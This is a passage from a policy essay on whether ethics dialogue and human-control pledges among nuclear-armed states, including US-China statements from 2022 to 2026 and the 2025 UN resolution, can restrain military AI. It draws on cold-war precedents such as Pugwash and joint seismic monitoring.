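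Americans have not agreed on the vocabulary among themselves either. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that the five principles are not sufficient to guide everything from development to operations. It recommends replacing "governable" with "safe", the term used by NIST, the civilian standards agency. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official explanation that "appropriate" is a flexible term. Even "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The White House has ordered a revision of the directive, so a foreign government that had learned the old definitions would have to check them again.

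Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian word *bezopasnost* each cover both safety from accidents and security against enemies, so an American who proposes talks on "AI safety" may seem to be proposing talks on national security. Experts in the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have worked on a joint glossary of AI terms to deal with such problems. American and Chinese scientists published a similar glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms in 2008.

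A glossary is useful even where it records two incompatible definitions, because the two sides then know that they disagree, but it has little effect on what they do. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council published an official glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, in a project that China led, and China's arsenal more than doubled over the following decade. Nobody expected the glossary to prevent that, but the buildup is a reason not to expect shared vocabulary alone to lead to restraint.

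### Agreement on practice without agreement on values

If states had to settle their moral differences before cooperating, they would wait a very long time. Political philosophers have studied how people with different values can live under common rules. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different moral reasons. For example, a devout Catholic may support religious freedom because she believes faith must be voluntary, and an atheist may support it because he believes the state should not enforce doctrine.

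Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, such as a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each state keeps the treaty while it benefits and would break it if the balance of power shifted in its favour. An overlapping consensus is more stable because each party would support the rule even after becoming stronger. That stability would be valuable for AI, where a state's lead may last only months. Such a consensus is conceivable on a few matters. For example, a Chinese and an American official may both want humans to decide on nuclear use, the first because the Communist Party must command the armed forces and the second because the decision belongs to an elected president.

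Still, Rawls was writing about citizens of a democracy who share courts and a constitution. Nuclear rivals share very little of that, and most arms control has been a *modus vivendi*. Rawls did think a *modus vivendi* could turn into agreement on principle, as religious toleration in Europe began as a truce between exhausted enemies and later became a principle. That change took generations, and AI is developing faster than that.

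In a 1995 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a less demanding kind of agreement, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing why. Judges do this when they reach the same verdict from different theories of law. Two states might likewise promise to announce exercises with autonomous aircraft near their common border, one to protect civilians and the other to avoid putting its air defences on alert. The notices would be equally useful in either case.

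Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Most national texts on AI ethics reflect this kind of agreement. Governments agree that AI should be responsible and controllable, but not on whether the drone in the forest meets that standard. A planner worried about his missile launchers would learn more from a narrow promise about drones, even if the two governments gave opposite reasons for it.

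Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and three Chinese co-authors applied ideas of this kind to AI in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argue that people often underestimate how much mistrust comes from misunderstandings between cultures rather than from real differences in values. Even where values do differ, countries don't need common standards for every use of AI, and they can sometimes agree on a practical question while disagreeing about the principle behind it. They want researchers to translate important documents, alternate conferences between continents and work on joint projects.

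The argument for better translation is persuasive for civilian AI but applies only partly to weapons. Better translation helps when people misunderstand each other by accident. But a foreign ministry may have chosen a vague phrase deliberately to keep a weapon programme outside the rules, and its rivals may already understand this.

The argument also creates a difficulty for the proposal, because states that can agree on practices without agreeing on values could negotiate about practices directly. Sunstein thought that silence about fundamental questions often helps people to agree, because nobody has to give up a deep conviction. An ethics dialogue would raise those questions. A meeting that began with the moral basis of military AI could easily turn into an argument about democracy or American bases in Asia, and end without any rules about drones.

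A narrow rule covers only the cases its negotiators foresaw, and AI produces new cases quickly. When one arises, negotiators who know why the other side accepted the old rule are more likely to guess what it would accept next. Some discussion of reasons is therefore useful, probably once the parties have a few concrete problems to work on. An AI ethics dialogue would be more promising if it started from the drone in the forest than from a list of virtues.

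Private experts can draft common principles even when their governments are barely speaking. *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, a 2025 policy brief by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group, draws on a dialogue among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The dialogue ran from 2022 to 2024, much of it during the war in Ukraine. The experts could write down a common position partly because none of them had to carry it out. The brief recommends transparency, explainability, respect for the law of war, human control, shared guidelines on ethics and possibly joint research. It also recommends prohibiting offensive AI capabilities, whereas Hegseth's strategy calls for AI that will make American forces more lethal.

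### Cheap words

Sceptics say that a state gives up nothing by declaring ethical principles, so by Kydd's reasoning a rival learns nothing about its motives from reading them. Principles can also serve as propaganda, and China and the United States each use ethics partly to accuse the other. China's condemnation of hegemony is plainly aimed at Washington, and the White House writes in its 2026 memorandum that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

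Governments also probably did not write the principles to reassure rivals. When the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the American principles, it said that a trustworthy approach would build confidence among users, soldiers and the American public, but it did not list Beijing or Moscow among them.

Principles can constrain a government more, however, if somebody can hold it to them. The GAO could embarrass the Pentagon in October 2026 only because the Pentagon had published commitments that auditors could compare with its work. Foreign governments can read the audit too, and they can learn far more from it than from the principles. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a 2026 draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would go further by writing the requirement of appropriate human judgment into law. A secretary of defence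 could then no longer change the requirement by revising a directive, because only Congress can change a statute.

The White House has moved away from outside scrutiny. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. That may work well for discipline, but a rival cannot see inside another state's chain of command, and China, Russia and North Korea have no independent auditor whose findings outsiders could read. A dialogue in which only US violations could be detected would be hard to defend in Washington.

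Even statements that are easy to make may help states that already want the same thing. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both want to avoid a crash, and either can help by saying "I'll keep left" without having to prove good character. Where nuclear-armed states have a common interest in avoiding accidents, they can likewise help each other by stating clearly what each will do. The statements have to be specific, though. Other states can't predict behavior from "we use AI responsibly", just as a driver can't tell from "I'll drive well" which side the other car will take.

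### Legitimacy and the states left out

Opponents of nuclear weapons worry instead that if the nuclear powers hold talks on the responsible use of AI in their arsenals, they imply that there is a responsible way to threaten cities with destruction. Successful talks might make this worse, since the public may feel less urgency about disarmament if it believes that ethicists have made the weapons safe.

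Almost all of the states promise that military AI will comply with the law of war, and this shared promise gives the objection some force. Su and colleagues point out that the promise may be redundant for nuclear weapons, and quote the International Committee of the Red Cross, which finds it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use such weapons lawfully. A serious conversation about AI ethics would thus lead quickly to the largest moral question, the ethics of deterrence, which the nuclear-armed states do not intend to negotiate and would have to leave off the agenda.

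But discussing how to prevent an accident does not require endorsing the weapons involved, and people who want to abolish nuclear weapons have themselves asked for preventive measures. The most prominent recent example is the Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War issued it on 16 July 2026, after meeting at the Vatican. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports more than 200 participants, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nuclear weapons researchers and religious leaders.

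The declaration is an appeal to governments, not an agreement between them. Over a dozen Nobel laureates signed it in Rome, according to Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026). The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) names two of them, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) also lists scientists, religious leaders and former political leaders among the signers, and the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly has invited the public to add their names.

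The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) rejects nuclear weapons as "permanent instruments of security" and calls for their verifiable elimination within an agreed time. It also asks the nuclear-armed states to review their systems for vulnerability to AI, lengthen decision times and cooperate to prevent misunderstandings. It evidently treats making the weapons less dangerous in the meantime as compatible with abolishing them. The declaration also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command but does not define "reckless", so every nuclear-armed state could oppose recklessness without changing its practices.

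The signers support part of the proposal for AI ethics dialogue and joint development. Clarke reports that an earlier laureates' assembly in Chicago in 2025 called on all states to hold more cooperative dialogue on AI's scientific, legal and military implications. The Rome text adds common methods for checking AI systems and a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced development. The signers do not suggest that states build military AI together, which would not suit those aims.

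In *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (European Leadership Network, 2026), Nikita Gryazin argues that the declaration's value depends on whether governments and companies turn it into practical safeguards. Gryazin suggests that while a treaty is out of reach, states could voluntarily exchange their national principles on human control, give notice of exercises with autonomous systems and agree on how to communicate after an AI-related incident. Of these measures, the exchange of principles is closest to an ethics dialogue. It would be more useful if each government also had to explain how its principles applied to a few difficult cases.

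States without nuclear weapons also have reason to object to being left out of the dialogue, since radioactive fallout would spread beyond the countries taking part. A forum of the five permanent Security Council members would exclude them, along with four nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The states that matter most for nuclear risk often stay outside the agreements reached in wider forums. More than 60 countries endorsed the text of a 2024 summit on responsible military AI, but only four of them had nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended but declined to endorse the text. A small group of nuclear-armed states could at least publish its definitions and invite other governments to question them. Countries such as Brazil or South Africa have no nuclear launchers to hide from drones, so they might find it easier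 to ask who could recall a drone once it is sent.

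## Human control over nuclear weapons

Among governments, the most widely accepted rule for military AI is that a person, not a machine, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some version of it, and the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces has said something similar. The rule is also much more specific than a promise to use AI responsibly. If agreement on ethics can restrain nuclear-armed states at all, the effect should be easiest to find with this rule.

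### What governments have promised

In a July 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, compares this with what the governments said separately. The Pentagon's nuclear policy review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for much the same actions. Britain's defence AI strategy promised only that "human political control" would continue, which concerns who gives the order. The joint wording is stronger than Britain's because it also covers the actions that inform a decision, and AI could do a lot of damage before anyone gives an order, for example by raising a false alarm.

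In 2023 the United States tried to put the principle of human control over nuclear weapons into a declaration on military AI that it wanted many other countries to support. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) reports that the United States dropped the principle after officials from states without nuclear weapons objected. Some said privately that promising human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. This worry seems to have faded since. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons asked all nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

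China joined on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is narrower than the 2022 promise, which also covered the steps that inform and carry out the decision. Pakistan had accepted the principle two months earlier by endorsing the 2024 responsible military AI summit's text, which has a clause on human control in nuclear decisions.

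### The vote of 2025

Mexico then took the matter to the UN General Assembly. Its delegate stressed that the draft would create no new mechanism and cost nothing, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). In the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm and implement this.

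The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. India abstained. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from Singapore's RSIS, states that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, which puts China among the abstentions and probably Pakistan too. None of the governments that would have to carry out the resolution therefore voted for it, although most had already accepted the principle behind it.

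In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three Western governments jointly told the committee that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their 2022 promise almost word for word. The complaint has some basis, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and for reducing risk, while AI might also make command systems safer. Lin suggests, for instance, that it could help to spot signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable. But this is a weak reason to vote against a demand for human control, and Japan, which had the same concern about balance, only abstained. The three governments may have been more worried about the text's scope. Their promise covered "critical" actions, which they could define themselves, whereas the Assembly asked for control over whole command systems and for published policies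 that others could hold them to.

India did not vote for Mexico's proposal, but in explaining its vote, India's delegate publicly stated that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons (Indian explanation of vote, 2025). The delegate also said that AI could improve nuclear command, that states lack a common understanding of the concepts, and that nobody should stigmatize a whole technology. A month earlier, Su and colleagues had listed India among the states with no clear official position.

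Russia has given no such statement. In talks on autonomous weapons, its diplomats reject "meaningful" human control and any discussion of forms and degrees of human involvement, and they consider it too early to negotiate rules for military AI. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russian opposition weakened the outcome of those talks again in November 2026. Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands the Strategic Rocket Forces, gave the clearest Russian statement on nuclear weapons in a December 2024 interview. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use them was "currently impractical", because the technology was not yet fully worked out, and that such powerful weapons need constant human attention. His remarks are not policy, however, and the technology has improved since he made them.

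Pakistan's position is harder to follow. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that applications of AI without meaningful human control "should be prohibited", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). If Pakistan then abstained on the Mexican resolution, it may have done so because the text concerned its own command system, whereas a general ban would mostly restrict India. China may have abstained for a similar reason, since its promise to Biden covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Israel has the additional difficulty that it does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily say who controls them.

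### The statements of 2026

In a September 2026 readout, the Chinese government stated the principle more broadly, writing that AI must stay under human control. This wording could apply to a missile or a chatbot, so it gives little guidance on nuclear command.

Two months later, Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two leaders agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI). He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

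These versions differ. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of a single truck to target, which "major military operation" probably would not. The phrase about decisions that AI makes even implies that the AI decides and a human merely takes part, which is less human control than Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. Bessent was summarizing a meeting in an interview, so his wording is no substitute for an agreed text. If he is roughly right, Washington and Beijing have extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons for the first time, but in a weaker form.

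### What counts as control

People who work on military AI often distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve the machine's actions beforehand, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can stop it. Su and colleagues found that governments have not agreed whether human control means the first, the second or something else. Switzerland voted for the 2025 resolution but complained, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), that it did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

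A definition of human control needs to specify how much the person can do and which steps the person must control. A person has formal control over a nuclear weapon if nothing can launch it until that person gives the order. Control is effective only if the person could also reasonably reject the machine's recommendation. This requires some evidence that has not passed through the same software, enough time to think about it, and certainty that a refusal will stop the launch. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons lists similar conditions, including sufficient information about the system and its surroundings and the ability to interrupt it, but states have not agreed to apply them to nuclear command.

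A pledge can cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, or also the warning and advice that precede it and the orders that follow. The table applies the wording of each statement to four cases, whether or not the state concerned has accepted that statement. Russia has accepted none of the statements.

| Case | 2022 promise (US, UK, France) | 2024 statement (US, China) | 2025 UN resolution | 2026 agreement, as Bessent described it |
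|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A leader approves a machine's recommendation in two minutes** | Allowed if people were also involved in checking the evidence | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| **AI filters early-warning data** | Needs human involvement if the filtering is "critical" | Not covered | Needs human control and oversight | Probably not covered |
| **The Soviet Perimeter system** | Doubtful | Allowed if officers decide | Doubtful | Allowed if officers decide |
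| **An AI-guided conventional strike on nuclear forces** | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed if a person orders it |

### Two minutes to approve

Suppose software combines data from a country's satellites and radars, reports incoming missiles, and recommends retaliation. The president has two minutes to approve. Lin describes almost the same arrangement, in which no human is involved until the recommendation reaches the national leader, and points out that it technically keeps a human in the loop and in political control. The president has formal control but hardly any effective control, because all the information comes from the system that made the recommendation.

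Lin's criticism applies to the British promise and the Biden-Xi statement. It applies less to the joint promise of 2022, because turning sensor data into a warning is surely "critical to informing" the decision. A government could still argue that an officer who glances at the screen is involved.

Two minutes is a plausible reaction time in a nuclear crisis. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, has put China's nuclear reaction time at "within a few minutes". An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

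Even before AI, leaders had very little time to decide and always depended on what other people told them, but those people could have doubts. Stanislav Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His judgment mattered because he stood between the computer and the leaders. A state could remove every officer in Petrov's position and still truthfully say that a human makes the decision.

### Filtering the warnings

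AI that only filters warning data recommends nothing, but it determines what everyone further up the chain of command sees. It might discard reflections from clouds and pass on whatever looks like a missile. It can report an attack that isn't happening or filter out signs of a real one. Militaries also have few examples to train it on, because there have been few nuclear crises and no large nuclear missile attacks.

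Lin tests the idea on an American false alarm of November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working command computer. A realistic training tape contains the data that sensors would produce in a real attack, so an AI that relied on those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Officers learned that the alarm was false by checking directly with the radar and satellite stations. To keep effective control, a state would have to preserve direct checks that bypass the filter and train people to make them.

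The Biden-Xi statement requires nothing of this kind. The 2022 promise might, but Lin says it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warning. Only the General Assembly's text plainly covers it, and no nuclear-armed state voted for that text.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. As former Soviet officers later described it, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the general staff. If it detected both, a few duty officers in a deep bunker received the authority to launch special rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered but rejected a version without the officers. Sergei Karakaev,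 the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

Perimeter arguably leaves formal control with people, because officers make the final decision to launch. But a machine determines when that decision passes to them, and they then have little evidence beyond what the machine provides. Whether they are free to refuse depends on their orders and training, which outsiders do not know.

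One argument for Perimeter is that a leader who trusts it can wait during an alarm, because retaliation will follow even if the leader dies. A leader without it might feel forced to launch on an uncertain warning. Automating some of the steps after a launch decision could therefore protect human judgment in making it. The argument depends on the system never mistaking other events, such as an earthquake combined with a broken cable, for a nuclear war.

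A pledge about AI might not cover Perimeter, since the original system followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. It might not cover North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces either. The law calls for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers the command system, which could mean a strike launched by software or by officers with orders prepared in advance.

### Conventional strikes

In its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Kimball may have had this attack in mind when writing about AI-enabled strikes on nuclear-related infrastructure. Su and colleagues say the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their source is a Pakistani institute, which has some interest in making the Indian strike look reckless.

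Indian commanders presumably ordered the attack, so humans controlled it, but Pakistani officers still had to guess what the missiles were carrying. The same was true when Ukrainian drones damaged Russian warning radars and bombers. None of the nuclear pledges covers such strikes, because the weapons are not nuclear and the AI is not in anyone's nuclear command. The strikes would satisfy even the agreement Bessent described, as long as a person gave the order.

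A rule against this danger would have to limit what states may attack. States could promise, for example, not to attack each other's nuclear command sites with conventional weapons, whether or not AI guides them. They would have to give up military options to do so, which probably explains why the nuclear-armed states have preferred to talk about human control.

### Why nobody can check the pledge

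Lin argues that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", since a determined state could disguise the purpose of its code even from inspectors. A pledge of human control is even harder to verify, because it concerns what people would do in the few minutes after a warning of nuclear attack. An inspector could watch officers study the raw radar data in an exercise but could not tell from this whether they would do so in a war.

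States can offer some evidence of formal control. India has published the structure of its Nuclear Command Authority, in which only a political council can authorize nuclear use. The United States describes the stages of its nuclear planning in an official handbook. Outsiders can compare these documents with later ones and ask about any differences.

Formal control also needs less checking than most promises, because leaders usually want it anyway. Few of them would give a general the power to start a nuclear war, let alone a program. The exception is a leader who fears dying in a surprise attack, the fear Perimeter was built to address. But a state that worries about being slow has a constant reason to weaken effective control by shortening the time for human review, and it can do this without changing its written policy. Effective control is therefore the part of the pledge that most needs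 verification and the hardest part to verify.

### Whether a cheap pledge builds trust

Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. If there is none, states gave up nothing by promising not to do this, so the promise does little to show that they are trustworthy. If 95% of trustworthy states and 90% of untrustworthy ones would make the promise, a rival that thought a state 50% likely to be trustworthy would raise its estimate to only about 51% after hearing it. A refusal would lower the estimate to about 33%, but states also refuse for harmless reasons. The United States, Britain and France voted against the Mexican text while repeating their promise in the same speech.

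The pledge can be useful even if it does not change either side's view of the other's motives. An American or Chinese officer who thinks a new system leaves too little to human judgment can now point to what the president said. The Trump administration dropped much of Biden's AI policy but joined Britain and France in repeating the pledge in October 2025. The pledge has therefore held up better than the Pentagon's general principles on responsible AI, though perhaps only because it has not yet required anyone to give anything up.

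### A class of one

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls the 2024 statement sensible and important, but doesn't think it is a template for harder agreements. McGuire argues that nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one" because Washington and Beijing would not willingly forgo the advantages of AI in any other military capability. An agreement on AI safety would have to limit what China can develop, and McGuire expects China to refuse as long as it hopes to catch up. McGuire also argues for tighter export controls, and the case for them is stronger if talks can't achieve much, but the reasoning about talks does not depend on that case.

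The reply is that a first agreement makes later ones easier, even if the parties give up little to make it. Some evidence supports this. In the 2025 resolution, the General Assembly cited the Biden-Xi statement and urged other states to make similar declarations, and India then made one when explaining its vote. If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi have since extended the idea of human control to major military operations in general, which one would not expect from McGuire's argument.

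American officials evidently take precedents seriously as well. In 2025 the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the delegation's fear that the resolution might lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The same belief in precedent can therefore work against agreement, because a government may refuse a small commitment if it expects larger ones to follow.

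McGuire's argument still applies after the Shenzhen meeting, in a slightly different form. Requiring a human to take part in a major operation does not stop either country from using AI to plan it, choose its targets and guide its missiles. The nuclear pledge also allows both countries to use AI in nuclear command, as long as a human makes the final decision. So far the precedent has led from one promise that required little sacrifice to others like it, and nobody has used it to obtain a limit that military planners would object to.

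A promise that goes slightly beyond the present one would be a better test of the precedent. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss human control separately for each function of nuclear command and identify the uses of AI they find most destabilizing. The United States and China could agree, for example, that officers on both sides will always be able to see warning data that no AI has filtered. Neither could verify that the other was complying, but each would have to spend money to keep the promise and might lose some seconds by doing so. Their acceptance or refusal would therefore be better evidence of the precedent's value than another statement that humans must decide.

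## Unofficial talks between scientists and former officials

A diplomat who discusses a limit on their own country's weapons may seem to be offering it. Private experts can discuss the same limit in Track 2 talks without committing anyone, and if the idea is poorly received, both governments can disown it. Experts who keep meeting also learn what the other side means by its terms. When leaders suddenly take an interest in a subject, these experts may have a draft ready, or may by then be working for the government. Boulanin and colleagues want the AI ethics dialogue to start with Track 2 talks, so its prospects depend partly on whether such talks have ever changed what governments do.

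### Pugwash and the test ban of 1963

The best-known unofficial talks of the cold war are the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had killed a Japanese fisherman, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. By 1962 the conferences had grown to 175 delegates (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018). Scientists came by invitation and as individuals, talked in private and published a statement afterwards. Joseph Rotblat, the secretary general, saw Pugwash as a place to air ideas before governments took them up.

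In 1962, an idea from unofficial talks between scientists reached the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries were trying to agree on a ban on nuclear tests, but an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union did not want many of them on its soil. At the Pugwash conference in London that September, the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney suggested seismic stations that would run without staff.

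Three weeks later, in a private letter to Kennedy on 28 September 1962, Khrushchev cited their suggestion as a possible way to remove American doubts. In his reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy agreed that the idea was worth developing, but he wanted many more stations than the two or three Khrushchev had mentioned and still wanted some inspections. According to a note to a later letter from Kennedy, Khrushchev agreed in January 1963 to move two of the stations to suit Kennedy. It probably helped that the idea came from British scientists, since neither leader had to accept a proposal from the other.

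But they never agreed on the number of inspections. They concluded a treaty in 1963 by leaving out underground tests, and with them the problem that the automatic stations were meant to solve. Pugwash may still have helped to keep the negotiations going, but *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough* (Pietrobon, 2016) gives much of the credit to Cousins, an American magazine editor who practised his own unofficial diplomacy.

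### Persuading the Soviet Union to limit missile defences

In the early 1960s American scientists came to think defences against nuclear missiles would make both sides less safe. If one side built them, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defences would cope better with a weakened retaliation than with a full attack. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues of this at Pugwash and in smaller meetings that grew out of it, and that these colleagues then persuaded their leaders. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each.

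Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, examined this argument step by step and found good evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American view, with reason, because Soviet strategy at the time was to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. He was more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who knew him attributed the change to informal meetings in between. Pugwash gave the Americans repeated chances to explain why limiting missile defences would be in the Soviet interest, though the idea did not originate there.

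The evidence that the scientists then changed their government's policy is much weaker. They had connections to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, but Rani found very little evidence that they appealed to these leaders directly. Soviet negotiators did use the American argument, perhaps only because it was a convenient way to talk to Americans. Soviet leaders may have concluded that the defences would never work, in which case they gave up little by limiting them. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that the leaders were still hopeful about the technology and needed a strategic reason to give it up.

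Those odds imply at most an even chance that the scientists made the difference. The chance is lower if American officials, who made the same argument to Moscow before and during the negotiations, would have succeeded without them. The treaty also needed Richard Nixon's agreement, and according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), his administration was seeking military advantage as well as stability and disarmament. Rani still counts the treaty as a big win for unofficial diplomacy. That seems generous, especially as Rani also thinks the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

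Rani found that the scientists came to trust each other, but that this probably did not make their governments trust each other more or become more confident that the other side would keep an agreement. If Pugwash affected Soviet policy, it did so by passing on an argument. This somewhat supports unofficial talks about AI, but it counts against the proposal's premise that trust gained in joint work carries over to military matters.

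### The seismic stations of 1986

The verification problem that Kennedy and Khrushchev had put aside returned when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. Ronald Reagan was not interested in joining him. American opponents of a test ban claimed that the Soviet Union could hide tests by setting off bombs in huge caverns, weakening the seismic signal by a factor of 300.

*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes a joint monitoring project in which all three physicists took part. In autumn 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist and close adviser to Gorbachev, suggested that private donors pay for a laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. He said it would need nobody's permission, but the project that followed needed permission from both governments. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources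 Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run stations around the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan and the Nevada test site. Velikhov obtained his government's approval over a weekend and signed the agreement. The NRDC chairman's contacts in the Reagan administration helped him get permission to ship the instruments.

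American seismologists set up the first of three stations near Semipalatinsk on 9 July, as Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The stations recorded higher frequencies than seismologists normally use for earthquakes, because explosions are easier to tell from earthquakes at those frequencies. The seismologists put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. The American and Soviet teams also recorded chemical explosions nearby to learn how well the rock under the test sites carried seismic waves. Soviet seismologists had to wait two years to work in Nevada.

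Unlike most Pugwash work, this was a collaboration, with shared stations and measurements. It also looks like a costly signal in Kydd's sense, since a government that planned to cheat on a test ban would have been less willing to let foreigners install the instruments. But the Soviet Union had little to hide because it was not testing that summer, and the visit also put pressure on Reagan to stop testing.

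The project's effect is easier to see in Congress than in the White House. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues write that Soviet openness had a dramatic effect on the House, but they are judging their own work. The Senate did not support a moratorium until 1992. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, which probably changed more Senate votes than the seismographs did. The law that George H. W. Bush signed that year also required negotiations on a complete ban, which led to a treaty in 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, although von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

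The same circle of scientists had a success that is easier to trace, because we know who proposed the idea, when, and to which official with the power to act on it. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that his country dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Between 1993 and 2013, uranium from about 20,000 warheads provided roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power plants. The sales earned Russia about $17 billion, which gave it a good reason to take part whether or not it trusted the United States.

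### American and Chinese talks on military AI

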